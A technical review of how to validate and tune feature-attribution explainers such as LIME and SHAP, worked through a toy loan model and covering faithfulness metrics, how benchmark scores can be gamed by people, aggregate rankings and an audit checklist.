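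The two nearest approved applicants have a phone line and either a job or a guarantor. With them as the background, the values become (−0.3, −0.3, 0, 0). The directions now point to getting a job or a guarantor, and no longer include the payment record. This is better advice, though the list doesn't show that either one alone would be enough.

We still have to choose K. If we use one applicant of each approved type within two changes of this applicant, K is 7 and the payment record reappears with a value of −0.06. The direction for the phone line also becomes negative, because two of the seven people have no phone. The phone line's Shapley value is still zero, so a careful reader would ignore its direction.

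Albini and colleagues tested counterfactual SHAP on boosted trees trained on two loan datasets and one wine-quality dataset. They simulated people who change only their top-ranked harmful features, in the directions given, and measured how far each person had to move, in percentiles, before the decision flipped. With K = 100, counterfactual SHAP led to shorter moves than the alternatives more often than longer ones on all three datasets. The alternatives used the whole training set, or everyone with the opposite label or prediction, as the background. The best K ranged from 10 to 100 across the datasets.

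The comparison favours counterfactual SHAP in two ways. The method was designed to do what the measure tests. It also had directions for each person, while the other methods had to use one general direction per feature, taken from that feature's correlation with the labels. Some of its lead may come from these directions rather than from the choice of background.

Even so, the rule is good when the question is specific. An auditor asking what the lender rewards across all applicants would choose the whole population as the reference instead. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference is a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the reference or presents the result as the only possible one.

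### Trade stability against local fit

A question like the applicant's rarely implies a particular kernel width. Visani and colleagues treat that choice as a trade-off. They measure local fit with R², the share of the weighted variation in the model's outputs that LIME's formula reproduces. A wider kernel makes repeated runs agree better but usually worsens the fit. OptiLIME looks for the widest kernel that still reaches a chosen level of fit:

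1. The user sets a target for R², written T.
2. The program runs LIME at p random widths. It gives each width a score of R² if R² is at or below T, and 2T − R² if it is above.
3. A Bayesian search, which uses the results so far to guess where better widths lie, tries m more.
4. The program returns the width with the highest score.

The score is highest when R² equals the target, T. If T is 0.9, a kernel width with an R² of 0.95 scores only 0.85, because the kernel is narrower than necessary, which makes the explanations less stable.

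Visani and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts the risk of death over 20 years, trained on records of 14,407 people with 79 features. With T = 0.9, p = 10 and m = 30, the search took 123 seconds for one person and 147 for another on a laptop. An extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for the first person, aged 65, and by 0.79 points for the second, aged 49. The second explanation needed a narrower kernel to reach the same fit, probably because the model curves more sharply around that person, and it was less stable.

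The user still has to choose the target R². Visani and colleagues simply consider 0.9 reasonable. A target R² is easier to think about than a kernel width because it specifies how much of the model's local behaviour the formula should capture. But a user who prefers 0.8 will get a broader explanation, and without ground truth, the user can't tell which is better.

OptiLIME also assumes that R² falls steadily as the kernel widens. The support for this is Taylor's theorem, which applies to smooth models, and an experiment with a single feature. The loan model breaks the assumption:

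| Kernel width | R² |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| very wide | 0.71 |

Two widths, 0.59 and 4.2, match the target R² of 0.7. At 0.59, the job gets an attribution of 0.03 and the payment record ranks first. At 4.2, the job gets 0.29 and ties with the guarantor for first place. Both widths have the highest possible score, so the search could return either. An auditor should plot R² against the width before accepting the program's choice.

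### Tune on a faithfulness score

The most ambitious rule is to choose settings by their score on a faithfulness test, as if the test were a set of labels. *Why Should I Choose You?* (2022) introduced AutoXAI, a program that automates this. The user states which properties of an explanation matter and how much. The program selects suitable explainers and metrics, then repeatedly proposes settings, produces explanations, scores them and combines the scores into one number. *PnPXAI* (2025) describes a similar toolkit, which scores correctness, continuity and compactness.

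The settings we choose depend on the criterion we tune for. Suppose we tune LIME's kernel width on the approved loan applicant, with k = 2. Comprehensiveness is 0.6 for widths above about 1.2 and 0.2 for widths below, so tuning for high comprehensiveness leads to a wide kernel. Sufficiency is 0.2 above that width and 0 below it, so tuning for low sufficiency leads to a narrow one. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives 0.4 for the wide kernel and 0.2 for the narrow one, which favours the wide kernel, but weighting the two measures equally is another unjustified setting.

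Faults in the test also affect the tuning. Picard and colleagues found that the deletion ranking of explainers depends on the replacement value, so two users who tune with different replacements may end up with different explainers. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) discusses a related problem in networks that make predictions about graphs. A common rule for these networks is to choose the setting whose explanations lead to the most accurate predictions on validation cases when the model is given only the explanations. The paper warns that this rule is unreliable if the explanations are out-of-distribution inputs. It proposes retraining the model's final classifier on such explanations for ten rounds before measuring accuracy.

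Guo and colleagues use test scores to train a new explainer, DeepFaith. For image tasks, they generate explanations with 14 existing methods, remove near-duplicates, and discard any explanation that falls below a threshold on any of ten faithfulness metrics. A neural network then learns to imitate the remaining explanations. Later training puts more weight on making the network's attribution scores correlate with the effects of removing groups of features. DeepFaith had the best or joint best average rank on the same ten metrics in all 12 tasks, which covered images, text and tables.

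The theory behind it assumes that one attribution can be best on all ten metrics. Its values would then have to rank every group of features by how much removing the group lowers the model's score. No attribution does this for the loan model. Removing the payment record alone lowers the model's score more than removing the guarantor alone, so the record would need the higher attribution value. But if the job is removed as well, removing the guarantor lowers the score more than removing the record, so the guarantor would need the higher value.

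The comparison with other explainers was also uneven, because LIME and KernelSHAP had only ten samples each. A linear fit with one coefficient per image patch needs at least as many samples as patches.

### Why a tuned score cannot validate the explainer

A score used to choose the settings is poor evidence that the explainer is good, partly because of luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.09 too high on average. Measuring the chosen setting again on fresh cases removes this bias.

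Testing settings on new cases doesn't correct flaws in the test itself. If a deletion test rewards heat maps for creating strange images, the settings that create the strangest images will score best on both the tuning cases and the new ones. Detecting this requires a second test with different weaknesses. For example, an auditor who tuned on deletion curves could plant a feature that the model must rely on and check whether the heat maps highlight it. Guo and colleagues evaluated DeepFaith on held-out cases, but with the same metrics that had filtered its training data. Its high rank shows that the training achieved its aim, but is not independent evidence that the explanations are faithful.

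In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) optimise insertion and deletion curves directly and check the result more widely. Their explainer, Ra-NEM, is a network that ranks an image's pixels. During training, it keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the classifier's confidence. They trained it on 10,000 photographs and tested it on 1,000 others.

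Ra-NEM had the highest average score, measured as the insertion area minus the deletion area, at 0.494. It came first on three of the four classifiers and fifth on VGG16, an older network, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues then used other criteria:

- Its explanations changed less under small input noise than those of the other eight explainers.
- After randomisation of the classifier's weights, the rank correlation between old and new explanations was only 0.051, as it should be.
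- On ResNet-50, replacing 16.8% of the input in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change the predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients.

This is much better practice than reporting only the score used for training, but the checks are not fully independent. The last one replaces pixels with zeros, as the deletion curve does. The first two test stability and dependence on the model, so they can't establish that the top pixels are the right ones. Møller and colleagues also compared three explainers using noise, zeros and blur as replacements. The scores changed but Ra-NEM stayed first, though it had been trained with those same three replacements. A planted-feature control would be a stronger test.

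### Higher scores with the same explanations

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how far a faithfulness score can rise when the explanations don't improve. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

They wrapped a text classifier in a second program. This program contains a detector trained to recognise whether the input is a full text, only the highlighted words, or the text with those words missing. It passes full texts to the original classifier, so the predictions and explanations stay the same. If it sees only the highlighted words, it reports complete confidence in the predicted class. If it sees a text without them, it reports zero confidence. Comprehensiveness on film reviews, with the top 10% of words as the explanation, rose as follows:

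| Explanation | Original classifier | Wrapped classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Randomly chosen words scored higher with the wrapped classifier than LIME's choices did with the original one. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, because the original classifier was already about 86% confident given only the highlighted words. On some other datasets, the classifier's performance fell slightly, presumably because the detector sometimes misclassified full texts as fragments.

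Hsia and colleagues also defeated a test called EVAL-X, which replaces the original classifier with an evaluator trained on randomly masked texts and measures how accurately this evaluator predicts the label from the explanation alone. The test is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the prediction, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". For each review, they selected the ten words most typical of the predicted class in the training data. The evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy on these words, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass, even though the selection used nothing about the classifier except its prediction.

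An auditor who tunes only an explainer can't produce the wrapped classifier's scores by accident, because the trick requires control of the model. The trick is a serious risk when the company under audit supplies the model and knows which test the auditor will run. Hsia and colleagues conclude that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are unsuitable as benchmarks, since a good benchmark should reward real progress when people compete on it. Researchers still use both scores. Mahale (2026) uses them in *Explanation Multiplicity* and cites Hsia and colleagues' result as one reason for reporting how many runs each metric discarded.

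### Test settings can decide the winner

An evaluator can also change the result by changing only the test settings. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched for settings that would favour a chosen explainer. They tried 18 combinations of commonly used values: three sizes for the group of pixels removed at each step, three replacements for those pixels (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur), and attributions with or without normalisation. The score is the area under the deletion curve, so lower is better.

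Changing only the replacement reversed the result on the handwritten digits of MNIST:

| Explainer | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Relevance propagation moves from last place to first. A paper could report either column and defend its choice by citing earlier work.

On small chest X-rays, each of the three explainers came first under some of the settings the search found, though KernelSHAP won only narrowly, by 19.55 to 19.95. On ImageNet photographs and pictures of clothing, the plain gradient stayed first even when the search was set up to favour another explainer. The danger therefore exists on some datasets but not all, and an evaluator can find out how large it is only by trying other settings.

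Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the explainers at every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. They count ranks from 0 for the best and divide each by the number of explainers. Relevance propagation averaged 0.29 across four datasets, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41. The gradient came last, though it ranked first on three of the four datasets at the settings they took as standard.

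The averaged ranks need checking before anyone relies on the order. On the clothing pictures, relevance propagation's average rank and zero variation imply that it always came second, yet it came third at the standard settings. The average of its four dataset figures is about 0.26, which also doesn't match its overall figure.

With this method, it is harder to make an explainer look best by picking one convenient setting. But Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that it takes much more computation, that the ranks depend on which explainers are compared, and that someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable. The average also weights every setting equally. Two of their three replacements are noise, so noise gets two-thirds of the weight on that choice. An average over datasets can hide the one result that matters to a particular user, so they recommend publishing the results for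 each dataset as well.

### Count how many defensible analyses agree

Mahale applied the same idea to a conclusion instead of a ranking, and to a different kind of explanation called a circuit, which is a set of connections inside a network that is supposed to produce one behaviour. Mahale looked for circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the correct one of two names.

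Mahale crossed seven choices: the search method, the way of disabling a connection, the altered text used for comparison, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the network the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. The share of pairs that disagree is

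F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where N is the number of analyses, n is the number that lead to a given statement, and the sum runs over the different statements. F was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next, with 28.5%, placed it in the late ones.

Standardising the metric helped most, but still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. Standardising the seed made almost no difference, so an analyst who varied only the seed would have found the explanation very stable.

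Much of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from ten connections to 10,000. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Feature attributions raise the same issue, because two lists of features can differ simply because one is longer, so an auditor should compare lists of equal length.

Failed runs can also distort the result. The rule for selecting circuits discarded 0.3% of the runs that used comprehensiveness but 78% of those that used sufficiency. As a result, about half of the remaining analyses used comprehensiveness, instead of the planned quarter.

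The study covers one model and one task, and it examines circuits rather than feature attributions, so its percentages don't apply to LIME or SHAP. Its procedure can still be used with them because it doesn't require knowing which analysis is correct.

### A procedure for an audit

For feature attributions, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Fix the settings that the claim determines, such as the reference input and often k. Raise the numerical settings until the output settles.
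2. For every other setting of the explainer and the test, write down the acceptable values and the reason for each, before looking at any results.
3. Write down the rule that turns the results into a conclusion, preferably as a short program.
4. Run every combination. If there are too many, draw a random sample of them.
5. Report the range of scores, the share of combinations that support each conclusion, the settings that change it and the number of failed runs.
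6. If anyone tuned a setting on a score, check the result with a different criterion on fresh cases.

The loan model makes a small example. Suppose we ask whether the Shapley list or the occlusion list has the higher comprehensiveness, allow k to be 1, 2 or 3, and break ties in favour of either the lower-numbered or the higher-numbered feature:

| k | Tie goes to | Shapley | Occlusion | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
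| 1 | lower number | 0 | 0.2 | occlusion |
| 1 | higher number | 0 | 0.2 | occlusion |
| 2 | lower number | 0.6 | 0.2 | Shapley |
| 2 | higher number | 0.6 | 0.2 | Shapley |
| 3 | lower number | 0.8 | 0.8 | neither |
| 3 | higher number | 0.8 | 0.2 | Shapley |

The Shapley list leads in only half of the combinations, so the results don't support the general conclusion that it does better. They do support the narrower conclusion that it does at least as well when the test removes two or three features. If the original claim was about the top two features, k should have stayed at 2, and both combinations with k = 2 favour the Shapley list.

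Mahale would accept the most common conclusion only if the share of settings that support it reaches a threshold fixed in advance, of at least 80%. This is a useful safeguard, but the share is not the probability that the conclusion is true. Adding five similar settings would change the share without adding much evidence. The list of settings that reverse the conclusion is often more informative than the share.

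### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They offer it as a suggestion, not as an agreed standard. For the Shapley values of the approved loan applicant, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Model and output | the lender's formula; the score of one applicant, 0.9 |
| Features and display | four yes/no features; signed scores, not rescaled |
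| Reference input | an applicant with none of the four |
| Meaning of a missing feature | it takes the reference value, 0 |
| Path or sampling method | every set of features |
| Mathematical properties | scores add up to 0.8; an unused feature gets zero |
| Approximation and seeds | exact; no seed |
| Sanity check | swapping the weights 0.6 and 0.2 changes the scores to (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0) |
| Faithfulness and stability | comprehensiveness 0.6 at k = 2; identical on every run |
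| Known weaknesses | the job and the guarantor can replace each other; removing both may create an impossible applicant |

The list is short enough for routine use, but a completed one can still mislead. In one example, Sarpong and Commey explain a credit model with TreeSHAP, and they report no sampling error in the entry for approximation. But the reference is a sample of 1,000 training records, and a different sample could give somewhat different scores.

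The checklist also covers which settings the researchers used, but not how they chose them or what else they tried. An auditor should add items for both, since researchers who tried 18 combinations and published the best one could otherwise fill in all ten items truthfully.

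## Why a list of the most frequent top features does not validate an explainer

Many people use a much simpler check. They run the explainer on many cases, average the scores or count how often each feature comes first, and accept the explainer if the top features make sense. The resulting list, called an aggregate ranking, has good uses, but it doesn't record which explanation belongs to which case, so it can look exactly right even when every explanation is wrong.

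### How people make and judge these lists

The usual score is the average absolute value of a feature's SHAP values. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a study of tiny particles that carry medicines to tissues outside the liver, computed this average over held-out samples for three models and combined the three rankings into a consensus ranking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give ten examples from environmental, medical and physical science. One selected the top 20 of 48 measurements in a model of physiological age. Another counted a brain feature as significant if its average was at least twice the average over all features. Most of these researchers used the list to decide what to examine next and were careful about discarding features.

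For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations to find out how organisations judge explanations. Among those who used explainers, feature attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley values were the most common type. The organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as the implicit ground truth. One company serves financial institutions whose risk analysts review the Shapley values before launch to check that the model uses the features a person would. The company thought less of LIME because LIME's explanations didn't match human intuition. It also planned to show analysts the average explanation for each predicted class, such as everyone refused a loan, so they could see whether the model behaves as they expect.

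*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners and researchers, all of whom had used SHAP, LIME or both. Eleven said their methods were not sufficient for their goals, and many found explanations hard to evaluate. They wanted explanations to reflect what the model does, but some described the ground truth they lacked as explanations written by human annotators. Comparing a method's output with those would measure its plausibility instead.

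Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of judgement in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They first watched 11 data scientists examine a model of people's incomes, using either SHAP or an additive model with built-in charts. The researchers had tampered with the data, for instance by setting the age of 10% of the high earners to 38. Participants noticed only 2.5 of six problems on average, though they rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at age 38 and couldn't explain it, but still concluded that it "makes sense".

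Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Their confidence that the explanations were reasonable did not differ detectably from that of the others. They were less confident in the model, however, which suggests that they blamed it for the strange list. The company in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews had blamed LIME. Neither the respondents nor the company could tell from the list alone whether the model or the explainer was at fault.

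Only 1.9% of the survey participants could accurately describe the score axis on the chart of overall importance, and 48% did not understand it at all. Yet one participant, who had seen the genuine SHAP charts, supported deploying the model partly because "the top features are reasonable".

### A hundred wrong explanations and a perfect list

Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants, all of whom have a good income and a clean payment record. Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score is 0.1 + 0.8·income for the 50 with salaried jobs and 0.1 + 0.8·record for the 50 who work for themselves, so everyone scores 0.9. If we keep the type of work fixed and use zero as the reference input, occlusion and Shapley values both attribute the full 0.8 to income for a salaried applicant and to the payment record for a self-employed one.

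Now give each salaried applicant the explanation of a self-employed one, and the reverse. Every explanation is wrong, but the list is the same:

| Explanations | Income first | Record first | Average score of each feature | Average fall when the top feature is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Swapped between the groups | 50 | 50 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shuffled at random | 50 | 50 | 0.4 | about 0.4 |

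The general proof is short. Write φⱼ(c) for the score of feature j in the explanation of case c, and n for the number of cases. The list uses

average score of j = (1/n) Σ |φⱼ(c)|

where the sum runs over the cases, or it uses the number of cases in which j has the highest score. Both are sums over cases, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. We can therefore hand out the n explanations to the n cases in any order without changing the list. In the example, there are about 10²⁹ ways to distribute 50 "income" and 50 "payment record" explanations among the applicants. All of them produce the same list, and only one is correct for everyone.

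A removal test on each case detects the swap because it runs the model on the applicant the explanation is supposed to describe.

Ordinary sampling noise can have the same effect as swapping explanations. If we estimate Shapley values for 100 applicants identical to the one in the original loan model, using a single random order of the features for each applicant, every explanation gives 0.6 to either the job or the guarantor instead of 0.3 to both. All 100 explanations are then wrong, but the average for each feature will usually be close to 0.3, so the errors cancel in the list even though each applicant's explanation still contains the full error.

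### What else an average hides

Signed scores can cancel when averaged. If a long credit history adds 0.3 to the scores of half the applicants and subtracts 0.3 from the scores of the other half, its average attribution is zero. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this but discards the direction of the effect.

Adding one sign per feature can't always recover the direction of its effect. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove that a feature can rank first by average absolute SHAP value and have no overall direction. In their example, the output depends on the square of the feature, so unusually low and unusually high values push the prediction the same way, and the best straight line through the outputs is flat.

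Their remedy is to take the top k features from the list and fit a linear regression on them to the model's outputs. The resulting table gives each feature's coefficient with a confidence interval, how much of the variation in the outputs the regression reproduces, and how much the coefficients change when the cases are resampled. This is an improvement because it compares a summary of the features with the model's outputs. If the regression reproduces little of the variation, the signs of the coefficients mean very little. The regression still describes only the model's average behaviour, so it can't detect swapped explanations.

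Taking absolute values also stops random errors from cancelling out. Suppose an explainer's scores for the useless phone line feature follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. Their average absolute value will settle at about 0.04, however many cases we add. A useful feature with a steady score of 0.03 would rank below the phone line.

Averages also hide errors about small groups. If 95 of the 100 applicants are salaried and five are self-employed, the correct average attributions are 0.76 for income and 0.04 for the payment record. An explainer that gives income the full 0.8 for everybody produces averages of 0.80 and 0. The two lists have the same order and nearly the same numbers, but the explainer is wrong about every self-employed applicant.

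*Regional Explanations* (2026) offers a compromise between one list for all cases and a separate list for each case. Its method divides the cases into regions where the model behaves similarly, and measures a feature's importance in each region by how much the error increases without it. Good regions are hard to find, and the method assumes that the model is roughly a sum of separate feature effects within each one. An auditor who already knows which groups matter, such as the self-employed, can make a list for each group instead.

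Duplicate columns can push an important feature down the list by splitting its importance between them. Kaur and colleagues included two columns that recorded the same information about education, and only three of the 11 data scientists in their study noticed the problem.

Some features' scores can't be meaningfully averaged across inputs. Another organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study used heat maps to check a model that detects drivers' facial expressions from video. Engineers could learn from the maps for one video, but the vice president of AI considered a map averaged over many videos almost useless. A pixel that shows a driver's mouth in one video may show the window in another, so its average score doesn't measure the importance of any particular part of the scene.

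### A feature that scores zero but decides the prediction

People also use these lists to dismiss features with tiny average attributions as irrelevant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a feature can be relevant even when its SHAP values are exact and their average is zero.

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main example, the data have two features and lie on a ring. The model's output on the ring varies with both features, but the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point. This is possible because interventional SHAP also runs the model at points off the ring, where there are no data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the model's outputs at those points to make feature 1's SHAP value zero.

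The example comes from a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. SHAP values are weighted sums of the model's outputs, so requiring them to be zero on the data gives a set of linear equations. The program finds outputs that satisfy these equations and differ as much as possible between two points with the same value of feature 2.

The same thing can happen in a model small enough to check by hand. A lender scores people on their debt and age. Four kinds of applicant exist, in equal numbers, and the scores in brackets are for combinations that never occur:

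| | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | (0.2) | 0.6 | (0.2) |
| Medium debt | 0.5 | (0.5) | 0.5 |
| High debt | (0.8) | 0.4 | (0.8) |

For real applicants, the score depends only on debt, falling from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.4 as debt rises. Consider the middle-aged applicant with low debt, and remember that a Shapley value averages over the orders in which features can arrive. The average score of all applicants is 0.5. If debt arrives first, we fix it at "low" and draw the age from the data, where half the people are middle-aged and a quarter are in each of the other groups. The average is then 0.4, so debt earns −0.1. If age arrives first, the average score for a middle-aged person with a randomly drawn debt is 0.5, and adding the low debt raises it to 0.6, so debt earns +0.1. The Shapley value of debt is

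½ × [(0.4 − 0.5) + (0.6 − 0.5)] = 0

It is also zero for the other three kinds of applicant. Age gets an average absolute score of 0.05, so it ranks first. An auditor who trusted the list would conclude that the lender judges people by age and ignores debt, when it does the opposite with its real applicants.

In the individual explanations, being middle-aged receives +0.1 for the applicant with low debt and −0.1 for the one with high debt. Averaging removes this clue that debt matters. A direct test is to change a middle-aged applicant's debt from low to high, which produces another realistic applicant and lowers the score by 0.2.

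*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives related examples for single predictions, in which a feature that matters to the prediction has a SHAP score of zero and the other features have nonzero scores.

### Shuffle the columns before dropping a feature

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' simple remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table independently, run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table and average the absolute scores. Shuffling creates the combinations of values that the explainer was already using internally, so the model's behaviour on them can no longer cancel out unnoticed. In the lender's example, shuffling produces all nine combinations, and the average absolute score for debt rises from 0 to 0.05.

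They prove that if a feature's exact SHAP value is zero at every point in this extended set of combinations, the model doesn't depend on the feature anywhere in the set. They also prove a version for small averages. Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are d features, and the feature's average absolute SHAP value over the shuffled data is at most ε. Then there is a function g that never uses the feature and satisfies

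average of (f − g)² < d²ε

over the shuffled data. For KernelSHAP, the bound becomes d²(ε + η), where η measures how far the calculation is from the result it would reach with unlimited data. The proof doesn't require KernelSHAP to be a good approximation of the true Shapley values, which is unusual and useful.

A small score guarantees that we can remove the feature, but a large score doesn't guarantee that the feature matters to real cases. For example, age and debt both score 0.05 after shuffling, though age makes no difference to any real applicant whose debt we know.

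The bound is also loose. A function that always returns 0.5 has an average squared error of at most 0.25, so the theorem is informative only if d²ε is smaller than that. With 20 features, ε must be below about 0.0006. The average is also taken over shuffled rows, where realistic combinations of feature values may be rare, so the error could be larger for real people even when the average is small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features, so their result is most useful to people who already planned to use SHAP for this.

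### Average and individual scores in a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared average SHAP scores with individual ones by intervening in a language model, GPT-2 small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain both classifiers.

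For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest SHAP scores for that sentence and the 20 with the largest average scores over 2,000 sentences. They switched off each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table shows the average rank correlation between the SHAP scores and these changes, with signs ignored under "size" and included under "direction".

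| Classifier and features tested | Size, individual scores | Size, average scores | Direction, individual scores | Direction, average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Linear, active only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network, all | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Neural network, active only | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Individual scores predict the size of the effect much better than average scores when the comparison includes all features, but Xie and Al-Moubayed point out a confound. The features with the highest average scores are often inactive in a particular sentence, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing. Individual scores have an advantage because they reflect which features are active. When the comparison includes only active features, individual scores predict no better than average scores for the linear classifier,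 and worse for the neural network.

Individual scores still predict direction better than average scores do, which fits the problem of cancelling signs, since the average scores here are averages of signed values. However, the individual scores do not predict direction well. Their correlations are only 0.09 to 0.14, and most of the gap arises because the average scores predict the wrong direction. Some of the errors may come from the set-up, because SHAP explained the classifiers while the test measured GPT-2 itself. The study covers one small model, one autoencoder and one task, so these gaps may differ in size in other systems.

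### Good uses of an aggregate ranking

The results for active features give some support to averaging. An average over 2,000 sentences may be a better guide to which features usually have large effects than the scores for one sentence. Averaging also removes sampling noise, as it did for the 100 identical loan applicants.

Many reasonable questions are about the whole model. One company in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews wanted to know which features had drifted since training and also had a large effect on the model, so it could decide which changes to worry about. An aggregate ranking is a sensible starting point. It can also reveal an unsuspected error. If an applicant's reference number ranks first in a credit model, somebody should find out why. A strange list is more informative than a sensible one because it gives the auditor something specific to test.

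Some questions about the whole model are better answered by measures other than an average of individual explanations. Sarpong and Commey describe one such measure, SAGE, which uses the Shapley formula to divide the model's predictive performance among its features. In SAGE, v(S) is a constant minus the model's average error on labelled cases when only the features in S are present. Sarpong and Commey add that SAGE scores do not automatically give a rule for selecting features, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. The five features with the highest scores may not be the best set of five, for instance if two of them are near-copies.

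A ranking can also suggest hypotheses about the world, but many researchers draw conclusions from it. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, 91% of which used SHAP. Of the 150 papers, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model, for example about what customers want, and another 15% used ambiguous wording. A typical claim was that the features with the highest scores influence the outcome most.

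Ragodos and colleagues simulated loan decisions with a known linear rule and trained a neural network on them. The credit score had the largest weight in the rule, and being married helped slightly. For one married applicant with no late payments, SHAP ranked late payments first and gave marriage a negative score. The first result may be correct, because in a linear model with independent features, a Shapley value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An unusually clean record can therefore produce a large score even if the feature's weight is modest. The negative score for marriage is harder to defend, and the network, the explainer or both must be at fault.

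Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use these explanations to form hypotheses about the data, then test those hypotheses by other means. That seems right, because even a perfect explanation of a model describes the world only as well as the model does.

### Turn the list into a test

Most of the tests in the earlier sections also end in an average, such as mean comprehensiveness over many applicants, but the tester first checks each explanation against the model on the case it explains. Swapping the explanations therefore lowers the average fall from 0.8 to 0, although it leaves the averaged attributions unchanged.

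An average of test results can still hide failures, as well as an explainer's sensitivity to its settings. With 95 salaried applicants and five self-employed ones, the explainer that always puts income first gets an average fall of 0.76, close to a perfect explainer's 0.80. The auditor should publish the results for each group and the share of cases that fail.

Which test to run depends on what somebody wants to conclude from the list:

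1. *The top feature matters most to the model overall.* Replace that feature in every case with values from other cases, run the model and record the average size of the change. Do the same for features lower down the list. The usual choice of replacement values applies here too.
2. *The explainer gives correct explanations of individual cases.* Run a removal test on every case, using its own top features. Then shuffle the explanations among cases with the same prediction and run the test again. Finally, use the top features from the aggregate ranking for everybody.
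3. *A feature near the bottom can go.* Average the scores over shuffled columns, then replace the feature in real cases and check that the predictions barely change.
4. *A feature raises or lowers the prediction.* Change it in both directions and count how often the prediction moves as claimed, separately for each group.

Testing a list of top features doesn't validate the explainer that produced it, because explainers that differ greatly on individual cases can produce lists that are almost equally good. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applied ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, to averaged rankings from several explainers. On census and credit data, the scores of any two explainers differed by at most 0.010. Integrated Gradients came first on the census data and LIME on the credit data. The paper describes an averaged ranking as "a coarser and different quantity" from an explanation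 of one case.

The second test evaluates the explainer directly. In the example with 50 applicants in each group, correct explanations produce an average fall of 0.8, while shuffling the explanations or putting income first for everyone produces a fall of about 0.4. This gap is the evidence that the explainer distinguishes one applicant from another.

If the individual explanations do no better than shuffled ones, the explainer may have missed the differences between cases, or there may be none. The auditor can tell which is true by removing each leading feature from each case and recording the effects. If the same feature has the largest effect for nearly everyone, one list may be enough. If the effects vary widely between cases, the auditor shouldn't give applicants these explanations as the reasons for the decisions about them.
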